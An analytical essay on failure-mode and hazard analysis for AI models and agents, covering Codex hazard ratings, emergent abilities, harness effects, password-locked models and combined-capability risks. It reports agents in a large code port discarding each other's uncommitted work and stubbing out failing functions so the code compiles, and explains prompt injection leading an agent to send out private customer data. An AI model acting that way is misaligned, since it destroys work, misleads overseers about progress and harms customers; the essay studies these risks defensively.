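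| Finitely many failure modes | Every failure falls into one of a fixed number of classes | Supplies the rows |

An FMEA doesn't need the number of dimensions to be small. A buyer can compare pumps by flow and pressure, but an engineer wouldn't try to derive a failure mode such as a seized bearing from those two numbers. The factor-analytic studies support this claim quite well, but we can infer little from it about the other two claims.

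An FMEA needs a fixed list of named capabilities, at least within a stated scope. Adding a row for "other" makes any list complete on paper, and the last entry in the Department of Defense's checklist of failure modes is similar. Such a row is harmless when analysts know from experience that few failures fall into it, but nobody knows how many would for a general-purpose model.

The hardest requirement to meet is a fixed list of failure modes. Even a valve doesn't strictly meet it, because it can leak at any of infinitely many rates. Engineers can still put all the leaks in one row of the table, because a slightly faster leak usually does slightly more damage and needs the same repair. An FMEA therefore needs a manageable number of classes, each containing failures with similar effects and remedies.

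Errors in text and code often can't be grouped this way. Changing a dose from 10 mg to 100 mg adds a single character and could kill the patient, while a paragraph of clumsy prose might do no harm. An analyst can put both under "inaccurate summary", but the row will have no single severity rating and no obvious remedy. Defining useful classes requires knowing what the text is for. The Geneva team had that knowledge, and a low number of factors can't replace it.

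### Closing the list by design

A designer might reply that she doesn't need to know everything a model can do, because she can list every action she allows it to take. This is the best argument for basing an FMEA on allowed actions, which can also produce a complete list of failure modes when the actions are simple.

Suppose the assistant issues refunds through a form with two fields, one for the customer and one for the amount, and the payment system accepts at most one refund per order. If we ignore timing, there are seven possible outcomes when a customer is owed a refund. Either no payment goes out, or a payment goes to the right or the wrong customer, and its amount is correct, too small or too large. One outcome is correct and the other six are failures. These categories cover every case, so the list is complete even if the model has undiscovered abilities.

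The effects could still vary widely, since an overpayment might be one dollar or a million. A limit of $200 per refund would make the overpayments similar enough to list in one row. The designer makes the table possible by restricting the action, which is often easier than predicting what a model will do with an unrestricted one.

Permission to run code removes these restrictions, because a script has no fixed fields. Even a script of exactly 100 characters, drawn from the 95 printable ASCII characters, could take 95¹⁰⁰ forms, or about 6 × 10¹⁹⁷. That number is finite, but no analysis could examine every form, so finiteness alone is of little use.

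Almost all of these scripts are gibberish, so an analyst would want to sort the rest by what they do. Rice's theorem, a result in computability theory, shows that no general procedure can do this correctly for every program. The theorem applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory, but real computers have too many possible states to check them all. Reviewers can check particular programs, and tools can prove useful facts about many of them, but the analyst can't have a complete table of everything that arbitrary code might do.

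She can instead list what the code has access to. The retailer might run scripts in a sandbox, an isolated environment with a copy of the sales table, one folder for results and no network connection. The sandbox would stop every script after a minute. The rows would then include a full folder, an unfinished calculation, unnecessary access to customers' addresses and a failure of the isolation. This list is short enough to check against the sandbox's configuration.

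It covers harm to the machine and its data, but not harm from what the script produces. A script that stays within every limit can still miscalculate demand and lead the retailer to order 10,000 unwanted coats. The retailer could limit this harm too, for example by capping the size of orders based on the forecast. The developer of the underlying model can't impose such a cap, because she doesn't know whether a customer will use a forecast to order coats or vaccines.

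## New capabilities from training, tools and better testing

Even a complete list of capabilities describes one system at one time. A developer can train a stronger model, a customer can connect the model to new tools, or a tester can discover an ability it already had. In 2022 OpenAI published a hazard analysis of Codex, a version of its GPT model fine-tuned on public code. The analysts explicitly based some ratings on what Codex could not do, so outdated entries are fairly easy to identify.

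### Rating hazards by the limits of Codex

Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues (2022), in *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models*, tested what Codex could do before they rated any hazards. They acknowledge that this order may seem odd, since conventional risk assessment assumes that engineers already know a system's abilities and failure modes. Nobody fully knew these for language models. The rows of the resulting table start from sources of hazard, such as uses of the model or the design of the product, rather than from capabilities. The capability tests supply evidence for the ratings.

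The tests used prompts that demanded increasingly complex reasoning about programs. Codex did fairly well with two or three related variables but poorly with four or more. It worked best on problems that fit within one function or module. It never produced a correct solution to a concurrency problem, in which several processes run at once and must share data safely, and it lacked the building blocks for complex cryptography.

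Each hazard rating has a number for severity, where 1 is catastrophic (a death, for instance) and 4 is minor, and a letter for probability, where A is frequent and E is improbable. The pair determines what the company should do:

| Severity | A: frequent | B: probable | C: occasional | D: remote | E: improbable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: catastrophic | Stop and fix | Stop and fix | Stop and fix | Upper management decides | Acceptable after review |
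| 2: critical | Stop and fix | Stop and fix | Upper management decides | Upper management decides | Acceptable after review |
| 3: major | Stop and fix | Upper management decides | Upper management decides | Acceptable after review | Acceptable after review |
| 4: minor | Acceptable after review | Acceptable after review | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |

One of the three sample rows that Khlaaf and colleagues published concerns software for aircraft and weapons:

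| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | State actors or others can freely build safety-critical systems |
| Trigger | Someone describes an aerospace or weapons system in general terms, and Codex successfully writes part of its software |
| Effect | Malicious groups more easily build systems that kill or injure civilians and soldiers |
| Initial rating | 1E, because Codex could handle only narrow tasks and tightly specified problems |
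| Controls | Limits on the number of requests and on nested or helper functions |
| Rating with controls | 3E |
| Check on the controls | Continuous evaluation of Codex's capabilities |

A catastrophic hazard rated E needs only a management review. At D, upper management would have to decide whether to accept the risk, and at C, the company would have to stop operations. Another sample row, in which Codex continues a programmer's buggy code with more bugs, was initially rated 2B, which meant "stop and fix". Codex's limitations led OpenAI to treat ordinary bugs as more urgent than weapons.

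The controls leave more room for error, because a hazard at 3E could rise to 3D without changing the decision. It isn't clear, though, why a limit on requests would reduce the severity from catastrophic to major, since one would expect it to reduce the likelihood of harm instead. Khlaaf and colleagues say it is still an open question how much each control reduces a risk.

### What a port of 535,496 lines changes

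*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, July 2026) describes a much larger piece of AI-written code. The programmer Jarred Sumner founded Bun, which runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser. He reports using a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code from one programming language, Zig, to another, Rust, in 11 days. At the busiest times, about 64 copies of the model worked in parallel, some writing code and others reviewing it. The new version passed the whole existing test suite, which makes more than a million checks, before he merged it. He later found and fixed 19 regressions, which are things that worked in the old version but broke in the new one.

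Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he has an interest in the result. Willison (2026) gives some outside evidence that the port is in use. Willison searched the program file of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, and found the names of 563 Rust source files, including parts of Bun.

The table below compares the port with the limitations that OpenAI found in Codex.

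| Codex in 2022 | The Bun port in 2026 | Does the limitation still hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Struggled with four or more related variables | Agents worked out how long each field in the program's data structures stays in use | No |
| Struggled with work across several modules | Agents translated 1,448 files and divided them among about 100 packages | No |
| Wrote no correct concurrent code | Agents translated code with overlapping operations, and reviewers caught memory errors in it | Not for translation; the port doesn't show whether the model can design such code |
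| Struggled with complex or general specifications | The old code and its tests specified almost everything | The port doesn't test this |
| Could not write complex cryptography | Bun uses an existing cryptography library | The port doesn't test this |

The reason for the E was that Codex could handle only narrow tasks or tightly specified problems. The port shows that agents are no longer limited to narrow tasks. It doesn't show that they can work without a tight specification, because a working program with a million checks is about as tight a specification as software ever gets. Sumner also spent most of the 11 days watching the agents and correcting their instructions. Someone who wants software for a missile and has only a general description of it is in a very different position.

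So an analyst can no longer use OpenAI's reasoning to justify the E, but the port doesn't show which letter should replace it, because the probability also depends on whether the user has the hardware and expertise and whether the model refuses. To rate the row again, she would need to test the newer model on general descriptions of complex systems. She would also need new controls. Limiting helper functions could slow down a model that completes one function at a time, but it makes little sense for a group of agents that spends days writing whole files.

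This hazard was already in the table, but its letter rating should change in light of the new evidence. Other events during the port need new rows. About two minutes into the full translation, several agents sharing a copy of the code began running commands that set aside or discarded uncommitted changes, interfering with one another's work. Later, when Sumner told the agents to make the code compile, they replaced functions that had errors with empty placeholders. Codex returned text to a user and ran no commands, so OpenAI had no reason to include a row for an agent that deletes work in progress.

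The two kinds of change can overlap, as the row about copying bugs shows. That row still applies in 2026, because the port reproduced at least one indexing error from the original code. Rust's safety checks stopped the program when the error occurred, whereas the old version would have written past the end of a block of memory on some systems. In 2022 the programmer could read each suggestion before accepting it, but nobody can read a million new lines that way, so tests and automated reviewers have replaced a person's judgement as the control. The old row therefore becomes two under the rule suggested earlier, that a row should be split when its parts need different controls.

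Khlaaf and colleagues expected some of this. They wrote that the risk from safety-critical software might grow as the model advanced, and called for ongoing evaluation, including in particular contexts of use. The 1E rating was reasonable for Codex but is now out of date. Repeating their tests on each new model would show when to change the rating. But those tests measure how well a model writes code to a specification, so they wouldn't detect agents that discard each other's changes, even if a model scored perfectly.

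### Larger models and sudden abilities

Training a stronger model can change many ratings at once, and *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) reports that some of these changes could not have been predicted by extrapolating from smaller models. It calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a test of simple arithmetic, for example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters (weights), and then did much better than chance.

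People could also be wrong about why a model failed. Given one example to learn from, the largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing on Word in Context, which tests whether a model understands what a word means in a particular sentence. Its developers suggested that the network's design or training method might be responsible, and proposed trying a different design. Google's PaLM, trained with about eight times as much compute, later passed the test without the major changes they had suggested. An analyst who had rated a hazard "improbable" because of GPT-3's design would have been wrong, even though the reason was plausible.

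In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the sudden jumps come mostly from how researchers score the tests. Suppose a task has *L* steps, the model gets each one right with probability *p*, and the test gives credit only if every step is right. If errors are independent:

P(whole task correct) ≈ pᴸ

For a task with ten steps:

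| Success per step | Success over ten steps |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

The model improves at every stage, but the score stays near zero for a long time and then rises quickly. A small test makes the jump look even sharper. A model with a success rate of 0.1% has about a 90% chance of scoring zero on 100 questions, so a researcher might conclude that it can't do the task.

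Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on arithmetic with the GPT-3 family. When they counted wrong digits instead of requiring the whole answer to be right, performance improved smoothly with model size. Adding more test questions showed that even the small models did better than chance. More than 92% of the abilities that others had labelled emergent on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, had appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scores. Schaeffer and colleagues admit that errors aren't independent, but the formula still reproduced the general pattern.

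Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation and thought it incomplete, partly because jumps also occur on classification tasks, which don't require a long answer. Schaeffer and colleagues replied with results for Google's LaMDA models on multiple-choice questions, where the jumps disappeared when performance was measured with the Brier score. This score measures how far a model's probabilities are from the right answer, so a model gets some credit for moving closer.

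Later work has not settled the matter. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) uses the same Brier score on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval, and still finds that performance begins to rise only after the model's error in predicting text falls below a certain level. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts that all-or-nothing scores can mislead, but reports abrupt changes in small models even with continuous measurements. *Agentic Large Language Models*, an overview from October 2026, still describes the suddenness of these abilities as contested.

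For hazard analysis, whether someone could have seen the ability coming matters more than which side is right. As *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out, Schaeffer and colleagues don't tell researchers to avoid all-or-nothing scores. These scores are often the right way to measure harm, because a fraudster who gets nine steps out of ten right usually doesn't get the money. Smoother scores are useful as a warning that an ability is developing.

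Suppose an analyst wants to know when an agent could carry out a ten-step fraud. Three successive models succeed at each step 50%, 70% and 90% of the time, so they would complete the whole fraud 0.1%, 3% and 35% of the time. If she had measured only complete frauds, she might have dismissed the first two models. With the per-step scores, she could see steady progress and calculate that a model with 99% per step would complete the fraud nine times out of ten. She could then raise the occurrence rating before such a model arrived.

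This works only if the fraud is already on her list, because she can't plot a curve for a task she hasn't thought of. She must also be able to score each step, which is easy for the digits of a sum but much harder for a persuasive lie, because a lie can succeed in many forms. Even then, the curve shows how performance has changed with model size or training compute, and a developer may also change the data and the training method.

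A smooth curve would therefore have been useful for the weapons row in OpenAI's table, because the analysts had already named the hazard and explained what kept it improbable. They could have tracked the size of program that each new model could write and reconsidered the E rating well before 2026. But the curve would not have shown them that they needed a row for agents that discard each other's work. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, a later reply to critics, Wei points out that researchers haven't tested every possible task, so they don't know the full range of abilities that have already emerged.

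The formula also suggests that a jump can occur without further training. Suppose the model that succeeds at 90% of steps is paired with a program that catches and repairs nine out of ten errors. The error rate per step falls from 10% to 1%, and success over ten steps rises from 35% to 90%.

### One model, two harnesses

Engineers call the software around a model its scaffolding. It includes tools, memory and the loops that control when the model is called again. In a test, the scaffolding is often called a harness. In September 2026, ARC Prize, an organisation that runs AI benchmarks (no relation to GovTech's ARC framework), published results for one model under two different harnesses.

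The benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. The model has to find out how each game works and what the goal is. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people, so 50% doesn't mean that it solved half the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives OpenAI's new model a score of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. Those are the best results under each harness, and they come from different settings for how much the model reasons. The full results allow a fairer comparison:

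| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harnesses differ in what information they retain for the model. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. The adapter also cost less at every effort level.

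ARC Prize keeps both scores because the Standard harness compares models from different companies under the same conditions, while the adapter shows how well a model performs with the features its developer built for it. Mixing the two makes it easy to misread the progress between models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how a widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9% with the adapter against 7.8% with the Standard harness for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. With the Standard harness for both, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large gain and is due to the model. At maximum effort, switching Astra to the adapter adds another 36 points.

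In an FMEA, the difference between the two harnesses would change the occurrence rating. Astra can learn some unfamiliar systems with either harness, so "works out how an unfamiliar system behaves" should have a row in both cases, but the analyst would have to say which harness the rating is based on. A developer who based it on the Standard harness at low effort would badly underestimate what a customer could get from the same model with better memory.

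ARC Prize also tried a third harness, PRO-LONG, which gave Astra a sandbox for running code. Astra wrote its own tools for each game, such as a program to find routes through a maze and another to model guards' movements. Permission to run code adds a new row to a table of granted actions, with failure modes that a player limited to game moves doesn't have. One is escape from the sandbox, though ARC Prize saw no evidence of an attempt.

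These effects are not new. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed ways to improve a model after its initial training and sorted them into five kinds: tools, prompts, scaffolding, methods for choosing among several answers, and better data for fine-tuning. To compare them, they estimated a compute-equivalent gain:

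gain = C′ / C

Here C is the compute used to train the model, and C′ is the compute that a model without the improvement would need to perform equally well. For example, developers fine-tuned Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It did better than GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates, although GPT-3 had about 20 times as much training compute. The gain was therefore more than 20, and the improvement took only about 0.1% more compute than the original training.

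Most of the improvements in the review had gains above 5. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and don't have high confidence in any single estimate. They also caution that a gain of 5 on one test doesn't make a model as good overall as one with five times the compute. Training a bigger model tends to help with most tasks, while a calculator helps mainly with arithmetic. So an analyst should expect many ratings to change after a new training run, but when someone adds a tool, she can start with the few rows it affects.

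The analyst may not hear about a new tool. Few organisations can afford to train a frontier model, but many can write scaffolding for one, and Davidson and colleagues note that these organisations may extend its capabilities in ways the developer did not anticipate. Some extensions, such as a better prompt for a phishing email, change a rating in the table, while others require a new row. One of their examples is a model connected to robotic equipment that synthesises chemicals. A table for the model alone would have no entry for mixing the wrong chemicals. They suggest a safety buffer, in which protective measures begin before a model reaches the level that looks dangerous.

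A technique that fails on an older, smaller model can work on a newer, larger one, so testing scaffolding on the older model may not show what it will do on the newer one. Wei and colleagues report that asking a model to reason step by step outperformed ordinary prompting only in models above a certain size, and that an early method of training models to follow instructions made smaller models worse.

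### What a failed test shows

New capabilities can come from scale, which changes the model, or from scaffolding, which changes the system around it. Better testing only reveals capabilities that were already there, so an analyst can leave out an existing hazard when elicitation (the work of bringing out what a model can do) is weak.

OpenAI gave an example two months before the Astra results, after investigating why GPT-5.6 Sol had done so poorly on ARC-AGI-3. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again. The harness also deleted the oldest moves when the record grew too long. OpenAI changed both settings, and the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

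The company has an obvious interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra point in the same direction. The case matters for safety because OpenAI already used both settings in ChatGPT and in its coding product (also called Codex). For those products, an analyst who relied on the 13.3% would have underrated an ability that customers could already use. Her rating would have been wrong from the day she wrote it, unlike the one in the weapons row, which went out of date.

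The same two settings can count as scaffolding or as elicitation, depending on the subject of the analysis. If the subject is a product that lacks them, adding them is scaffolding because it changes the product. If the subject is the model, or a product that already has them, adding them to the test is elicitation because it only improves the measurement.

In this case the score was low but not zero, so the correction changed a rating. A test can also miss an ability completely. Researchers study this problem by deliberately hiding an ability in a password-locked model. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), the researchers collect a strong model's answer and a weak model's answer to each problem. They then train the locked model to give the strong model's answer if the prompt contains a password, and the weak model's answer if it doesn't.

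The default password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", placed before and after the problem. In 80% of the examples with weak answers, the researchers included a wrong password, such as a remark about catching a swordfish, so that the model would not respond to just any odd sentence. Such a model would look weak to someone who tested it without the password. The researchers know it has the ability because they put it there, so they can check whether a particular elicitation method brings it out.

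The experiment separates two reasons why a failed test doesn't prove that an ability is absent. One is that the test may include too few attempts. If a model fails 100 times out of 100, its true success rate under those conditions could still be about 3%, since a model with that rate would fail every time in about 5% of such tests (0.97¹⁰⁰). At that rate, if 50,000 users made one attempt each, about 1,500 would succeed. The analyst can reduce this uncertainty by running more attempts.

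The other reason is the choice of conditions, and more attempts under the same conditions don't help. A million failures without the password reveal almost nothing about how the model performs with it. Ordinary models can be similarly sensitive to wording. Khlaaf and colleagues found that one word in a prompt often decided whether Codex got a program right, which they said made it hard to be certain how proficient it was. Their finding that Codex could not write concurrent code may well have been correct, but strictly it applies only to the prompts they tried.

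When a test fails to find an ability, that is evidence that the model lacks it, and the evidence is stronger if the method more often finds abilities that are really there. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that a model can write a certain kind of malicious program, and her tests don't get it to write one. The figures below are illustrative and assume that the tests never show an ability the model lacks.

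| Method of elicitation | Chance of finding the ability if it exists | Chance that it exists after a failed test |
|---|---|---|
| One simple prompt | 30% | 41% |
| Several prompts, with tools | 60% | 29% |
| Fine-tuning on good examples | 95% | 5% |

For the first method, the calculation is 0.5 × 0.7 ÷ (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.41. A failure with one simple prompt barely changes her opinion, while a failure after thorough fine-tuning would support a low rating. Researchers can estimate the middle column with password-locked models, by locking the same ability in many models and counting how often each method recovers it.

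That estimate depends on whether naturally hidden abilities resemble the artificial ones. A locked model has learned to copy a weaker model unless it sees a particular phrase. An ordinary model may fail because the harness erased its notes, because it lacked the right tool, or because it needs a hundred attempts. A method that works well on locked models may work poorly on these other failures.

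## Hazards that arise from combinations of capabilities

An analyst can identify every capability of a system, rate each one correctly, and still miss a hazard that requires several of them. Capabilities interact when two or more together produce an effect that none of them produces alone. The best-known example for AI agents requires three capabilities.

### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

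*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) warns users against combining, in one agent, access to private data, exposure to content that an attacker might have written, and a way to send information to the outside world. Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives its operator's instructions and the documents it is working on as a single stream of text. An attacker who plants an instruction in an email or a web page may therefore get the agent to look up private data and send it out.

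Willison lists 17 cases between April 2023 and June 2025, in products from Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and others. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. They can't do that for users who connect tools from different sources, because the combination doesn't exist until the user makes it.

The retailer's assistant already reads customers' emails and queries the sales database. Suppose it also gets permission to send emails. An analyst rates each capability separately on ARC's scales, with minimums of 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood. The entries are illustrative.

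| Capability | What could go wrong | Effect | Impact | Likelihood | Meets both minimums? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads customers' emails | Follows an instruction from a stranger | Staff get a misleading summary | 2 | 4 | No |
| Queries the sales database | Retrieves more records than it needs | An employee sees some irrelevant rows | 2 | 3 | No |
| Sends emails | Writes to the wrong customer | A customer gets a puzzling message | 2 | 3 | No |

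All three rows look acceptable individually. But if the assistant has all three permissions, a stranger's email could lead it to look up thousands of customers' addresses and send them outside the company. The analyst might rate this hazard 5 for impact and 4 for likelihood, but the table has no row for it.

Only one thing goes wrong in this example, when the assistant obeys the stranger. The database and the email tool then work as specified. The analyst could have followed FMEA's rule of considering one failure at a time and still found the theft, by tracing that failure through to its effect on the whole system. She missed it because she rated each effect as if the other two capabilities were absent. The first row should have been rated 2 before the retailer connected the email tool and 5 afterwards, although nothing about reading emails had changed.

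Dividing the table differently wouldn't necessarily reveal hazards that arise from combinations. Willison describes a single GitHub tool that could read public comments, open private code and publish changes. A table of tools would list it in one row and a table of capabilities in several, but with either table, analysts still have to consider what those abilities could do together.

### Combined risks in ARC and in PRA for AI

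Khoo and colleagues count "combinatorial risks", which come from two or more capabilities interacting, as a common kind of residual risk. Residual risks are those that remain after a team has put its controls in place. Another common kind is a weakness in the controls, such as a filter trained on old attacks that fails to detect a new one.

A team that follows this order considers combinations last, after choosing controls for the rows that met its minimums. No row in the retailer's table met them, so the team would choose no controls and all of the combined risk would remain. Khoo and colleagues say that residual risks are hard to identify because they depend so much on the particular system. That's true, but the developer declares the system's capabilities in the first step, so the team could start looking at combinations then.

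ARC's register would probably cover this theft anyway, because it links prompt injection to all nine categories of harm, whatever else the agent can do. But this link, like the rest of the register, helps only with known dangers.

Wisakanto and colleagues list "higher-order capabilities" among the basic difficulties of assessing AI, since risks often come from unexpected interactions between capabilities. In their framework, the assessor asks whether two aspects of the system could together create a new route to harm, make an existing risk worse, or change its character. For three or more aspects, the assessor collects known threats and brainstorms new ones instead of going through every combination.

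Wisakanto and colleagues give an example of a three-way risk in which a system has advanced logical reasoning, detailed knowledge of cybersecurity and privileged access to a computer system. Together these could let it plan a sophisticated attack that no two of them would allow. In their classification, only the reasoning is a capability. The cybersecurity knowledge is domain knowledge and the privileged access is an affordance, so a table that listed only capabilities in this sense would omit both.

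Analyzing capabilities in pairs can still give some protection against hazards that involve three. An analyst who considers the retailer's database and email tool together will probably notice that the assistant could send out customers' details by accident. If she then blocks any email that contains another customer's address, she also makes the deliberate theft harder, even though she never thought of it.

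### Two safe agents that are unsafe together

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) formalizes the problem mathematically. It defines a capability as a functional ability to transform information, whether that ability comes from an AI model, a tool, a software service or a process in which people help. The definition covers both the actions a system is permitted to take and the abilities of the model itself.

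A capability graph is the usual way to show how capabilities depend on one another. It has a dot for each capability, and an arrow from *u* to *v* means that having *u* is enough by itself to make *v* available. For example, an arrow could run from "query the sales database" to "count last week's refunds".

The trouble starts when something requires two capabilities. Imagine that the retailer has two agents. One can look up customers' addresses but can't contact anyone outside the company. The other can write to anyone but can't see any addresses. The retailer wants to be sure that no agent can send a customer's address to a stranger. There are four ways to draw arrows from the two capabilities to this forbidden outcome, and each gives at least one wrong answer:

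| Arrows to the forbidden outcome | Agent that looks up addresses | Agent that sends messages | Both agents together |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Safe | Safe | Safe (wrong) |
| From looking up | Unsafe (wrong) | Safe | Unsafe |
| From sending | Safe | Unsafe (wrong) | Unsafe |
| From both | Unsafe (wrong) | Unsafe (wrong) | Unsafe |

Because every arrow in the graph has a single starting point, two agents together can reach only what at least one of them could already reach alone. The graph therefore cannot represent an outcome that requires both agents.

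Spera therefore uses a directed hypergraph, in which one arrow can have several starting points. Each arrow is a rule (*S*, *T*), which means that once all the capabilities in *S* are present, all those in *T* become available. The retailer's example needs one rule:

({look up, send}, {disclose})

To find out what an agent can do, the analyst starts with the set of capabilities it has, *A*. She applies every rule whose requirements are met, adds the results and repeats this until nothing new appears. The final set is the closure of *A*, or cl(*A*). If *F* is the set of forbidden capabilities, then *A* is safe when cl(*A*) contains nothing from *F*. For the two agents:

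cl({look up}) = {look up}

cl({send}) = {send}

cl({look up, send}) = {look up, send, disclose}

With *F* = {disclose}, each agent is safe alone, but the pair is unsafe. This example is the whole proof of the main theorem that two sets of capabilities can each be safe while their union is unsafe. Spera considers the proof's simplicity a strength because it shows how little is needed for the problem to arise.

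The theft from the retailer has the same structure but requires three capabilities instead of two. Any one or two of them are safe, but all three together are not. An agent can also reach a forbidden capability several steps after starting from the ones the analyst granted. In Spera's example, an agent that books a trip to Paris starts with two capabilities (interpreting the request and retrieving the traveller's profile) and gains ten more over five rounds of applying the rules.

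In the model, removing capabilities from a safe set never makes it unsafe, so an auditor only needs a list of the unsafe combinations that contain no smaller unsafe combination. When a new agent joins a group, the auditor pools the group's capabilities and checks whether they include any combination on the list. The list could still be long, with up to 1,716 combinations for 13 capabilities.

Two of the paper's other results are wrong. It claims that extra capabilities bring diminishing returns, but its own example shows the opposite. Adding "send" to an agent with no capabilities gives it one new capability, while adding "send" to an agent that can look up addresses gives it two. The paper also says that checking whether an unsafe combination is minimal, meaning that removing any member makes it safe, is coNP-complete, a class of problems with no known fast general method. Under the paper's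 own definitions the check is easy, because the auditor only has to compute the closure of the combination and then compute it again with each member removed in turn. Neither error affects the main theorem.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem proves that checking each agent separately can't guarantee the safety of a group, but it doesn't establish whether any particular pair of real agents is dangerous or how often dangerous pairs occur.

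It also assumes that someone has written down the capabilities, the rules and the forbidden outcomes. In the two-agent example, an analyst who can write the rule has already discovered the hazard. The closure helps when a hazard depends on a long chain of rules, each of which looks harmless, because a computer can follow the chain more reliably than a person. But if the analyst leaves out a rule, the method can classify an unsafe system as safe.

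The formal model also simplifies by treating each capability as either present or absent, so it cannot represent an AI model that succeeds in 3% of attempts. It assumes that agents never lose capabilities and that adding a capability never makes a system safer. In practice, the retailer could reduce the risk by adding an agent that checks outgoing messages. An analyst could represent this agent by deleting the rule for disclosure, but only if the agent always works.

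Taking the union of two agents' capabilities also assumes that the agents can combine them, which they can't do if they never exchange information, directly or through shared files. In 2026, however, groups of agents acted together in ways their operators had not authorised, which suggests that analysts shouldn't simply assume that agents are isolated from each other.

Spera acknowledges that the mathematics isn't new. Logicians already knew that rules with several conditions behave this way, and security researchers have studied for decades how an attacker can combine small permissions into a larger one. Fault trees have long used "AND" gates for events that require several causes. The paper's contribution is to apply the idea to AI agents.

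However, it goes too far in saying that designing the components better can't fix the problem. The retailer could refuse every agent permission to send messages outside the company. No group of those agents could then disclose an address by message, unless some other capability, such as running scripts with a network connection, let them send messages anyway.

Spera also looked for joint requirements in 900 records of agents and tools at work, from two public collections. About 42.6% of the records contained at least one, with 47.4% in one collection and 36.5% in the other. An automatic rule identified the requirements in the first collection, and human annotators checked a tenth of the records. The same team processed both collections, and a planned replication on two others was still pending when the paper appeared. Even if the figure is right, nearly all of these requirements are probably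 harmless, such as needing both a price and a visa check before booking a flight. The result shows that capabilities often depend on one another jointly, but not how often the joint result is harmful. An analyst who draws only arrows from one capability to another will therefore misdescribe many ordinary systems.

### How many combinations there are

If nobody knows which combinations of capabilities are dangerous, an analyst might consider reviewing them all. A system with *n* capabilities has 2ⁿ − *n* − 1 combinations of two or more.

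| Capabilities | Pairs | Triples | All combinations of two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (ARC's Researcher) | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 7 (ARC's Vibe Coder) | 21 | 35 | 120 |
| 13 (ARC's full list) | 78 | 286 | 8,178 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 19,600 | About 1.1 quadrillion |

At ten minutes each, the four combinations for Researcher would take less than an hour, and the 78 pairs from ARC's full list would take 13 hours. All 8,178 combinations from that list would take about 34 working weeks. The taxonomy by Wisakanto and colleagues has 43 aspects outside its impact domains, which make 903 pairs and 12,341 triples. The pairs would take about 150 hours and the triples about a year of full-time work, which explains why they recommend going through pairs but not triples.

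The count overstates the work in one respect, because an analyst who knows that three capabilities are dangerous together doesn't need to rediscover that hazard in every larger combination that includes them. With 13 capabilities, 1,024 of the 8,178 combinations contain any given triple. But a larger combination may also create a second hazard, so she can't exclude all 1,024 from the analysis.

Ten minutes per combination is also unrealistic for model abilities. An analyst can quickly see what a database and an email tool might do together, but it's much less clear what a model could do by combining "planning" and "understanding other minds", because that depends on how good the model is at each and what someone asks it to do.

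### Taking away one of the three

When a dangerous combination is already known, the simplest remedy is to make sure that no agent has all of it. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns Willison's warning into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes inputs that may be untrustworthy.
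- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

The last is broader than Willison's outward channel because it includes actions such as deleting a file. An agent that needs all three must be supervised, for example by a person who approves its actions.

The retailer would have to give something up in each case:

| What the retailer takes away | The new arrangement | What it costs |
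|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy inputs | The assistant reads only emails from staff | It can't help customers directly |
| Private data | The assistant has no access to the sales database | It can't tell customers where their orders are |
| External communication | The assistant drafts replies and an employee sends them | Someone has to read every draft |

People are poor at the kind of checking that the last arrangement requires. Willison reports a study that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding assistant that asked permission for its actions. Partway through, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Anthropic had an interest in the comparison because it was arguing for its own automatic checks, which it says would have blocked 89% of the commands. But Meta also says that a user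 may confirm a warning without reading it.

A narrower restriction may work better than a person's approval. The retailer could verify the customer's identity and limit each database query to that customer's orders. The assistant would then have nobody else's data to disclose, and it could still answer most questions. Letting the assistant reply only to the customer who wrote wouldn't help, because that customer may be the attacker.

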